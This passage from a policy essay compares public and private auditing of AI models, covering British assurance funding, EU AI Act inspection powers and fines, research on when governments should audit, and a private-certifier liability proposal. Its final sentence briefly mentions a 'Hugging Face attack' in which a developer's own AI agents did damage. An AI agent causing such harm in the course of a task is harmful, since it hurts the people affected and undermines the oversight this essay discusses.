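The British government supports private auditors separately. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the science and technology department announced an £11 million fund for new ways to assess AI systems. The department had earlier estimated that more than 500 firms in Britain sold some kind of AI assurance, though only 84 specialised in it. Routine checks therefore seem to have a market already, and public money seems more useful for developing methods no single firm would pay for.

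Audits need better methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that building tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know is still "notoriously difficult." Paying for more audits will not help much if they use an unreliable test, but a better test could improve every later audit that uses it, whoever pays.

### The European Union's power to inspect

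The EU has stronger legal powers. Article 92 of its AI Act allows the European Commission, through its AI Office, to evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer complies with the law, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

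A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model. The Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 for outside help with AI safety, including tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control. Under these contracts, the Commission pays private specialists and decides what they examine, so they have no reason to please the developer.

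The AI Office can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, that is €600 million, roughly 200 times the largest single fine in Illinois. A fine that large could exceed the profit from releasing a model early.

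Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, however, developers that sign the safety chapter agree to find and pay independent external evaluators for many of their riskiest models. A developer can go without them if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. This exception keeps a shortage from stopping every release, but it also means that the amount of outside testing depends on the supply of good evaluators. Public money for training evaluators could therefore make the rule stricter in practice without changing the law.

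### When should public bodies do the audit?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine high-risk industries to decide how governments should divide the work with private firms. It recommends direct public involvement where the risks are severe, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify.

These conditions fit tests that check for dangerous abilities and need access to a model's inner workings. To find out whether a model can help attack a power grid, for instance, testers may need both the developer's secrets and classified information about the grid. A government can combine the two more easily than a private firm can. A wrong test result would also harm people who never bought the model.

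Stein and colleagues think private auditors under public supervision may be more efficient for checks of a company's management and security, which are common in other industries, and for "black-box" tests, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A sepsis system suits black-box testing because its accuracy is fairly easy to measure.

High inspection costs are therefore a reason for governments to take part in some audits, but only when the risks are severe or the information is sensitive. If a product is expensive to check and can do little harm, the check may not be worth doing.

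Public auditors would need many more staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds, as in nuclear safety and medicine. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff and does not yet audit every leading developer in depth. The comparison with older industries is limited, because nuclear reactor designs change far more slowly than AI models.

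Developers, rather than taxpayers, could pay for a public auditor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and drug companies' fees fund much of the US government's review of new medicines. An AI agency could likewise charge developers while choosing its own staff and tests. But an agency may become too friendly with an industry that funds it, particularly if companies can negotiate the fees. Setting the fees by law and charging them whatever the audit finds would make that less likely.

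### The case for leaving it to private certifiers

Opponents of public involvement have several good arguments. AI companies pay far more than governments, so public bodies struggle to hire and keep experts. A slow review can delay a useful product, which harms people if the product would have diagnosed disease or found a security flaw. Political conflict is another risk. Basu describes Amodei as a hate figure for Trump's supporters, and a company with such a leader might reasonably doubt that a federal test would be fair.

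Government approval can also make customers careless. If a model has passed an official test for cyberattacks, a hospital may assume it is safe for patients too. Private auditors may also be unable to compete with free government testing, so fewer would remain if the public programme later lost its funding.

Dean Ball's 2025 proposal is meant to avoid these problems. It would protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse, but a developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose the protection. Private bodies would write the safety standards, and the government would license the certifiers and check their work. Developers would presumably pay for their certificates, so taxpayers would fund only the supervision.

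Several certifiers could try different standards and update them faster than a legislature could. If one standard turned out to be poor, not every developer would have to follow it.

The weakness is that a developer would prefer the certifier that offers the same protection for the least effort. Suppose the protection is worth $10 million, and meeting a strict certifier's standards costs $5 million while meeting a lax one's costs $1 million. A developer would gain $5 million with the strict certifier and $9 million with the lax one, so every developer would choose the lax one.

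The government could change this by withdrawing the licences of lax certifiers and cancelling their clients' protection. If there is a 50% chance of that, the lax certificate is worth only $4 million on average after costs, and the strict one becomes the better choice. In this example, the government has to catch lax certifiers more than 40% of the time to make the strict certificate the better choice. That would take skilled staff and access to developers' records, so the proposal still requires public expertise.

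The protection from lawsuits is the most disputed part. The Institute for Security and Technology relies on liability for severe harm to give developers a reason to take their other obligations seriously, and it describes a framework with no blanket exemption. Ball would exempt certified developers from liability for customers' misuse. A certified developer would still be liable in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where the developer's own agents did the damage.
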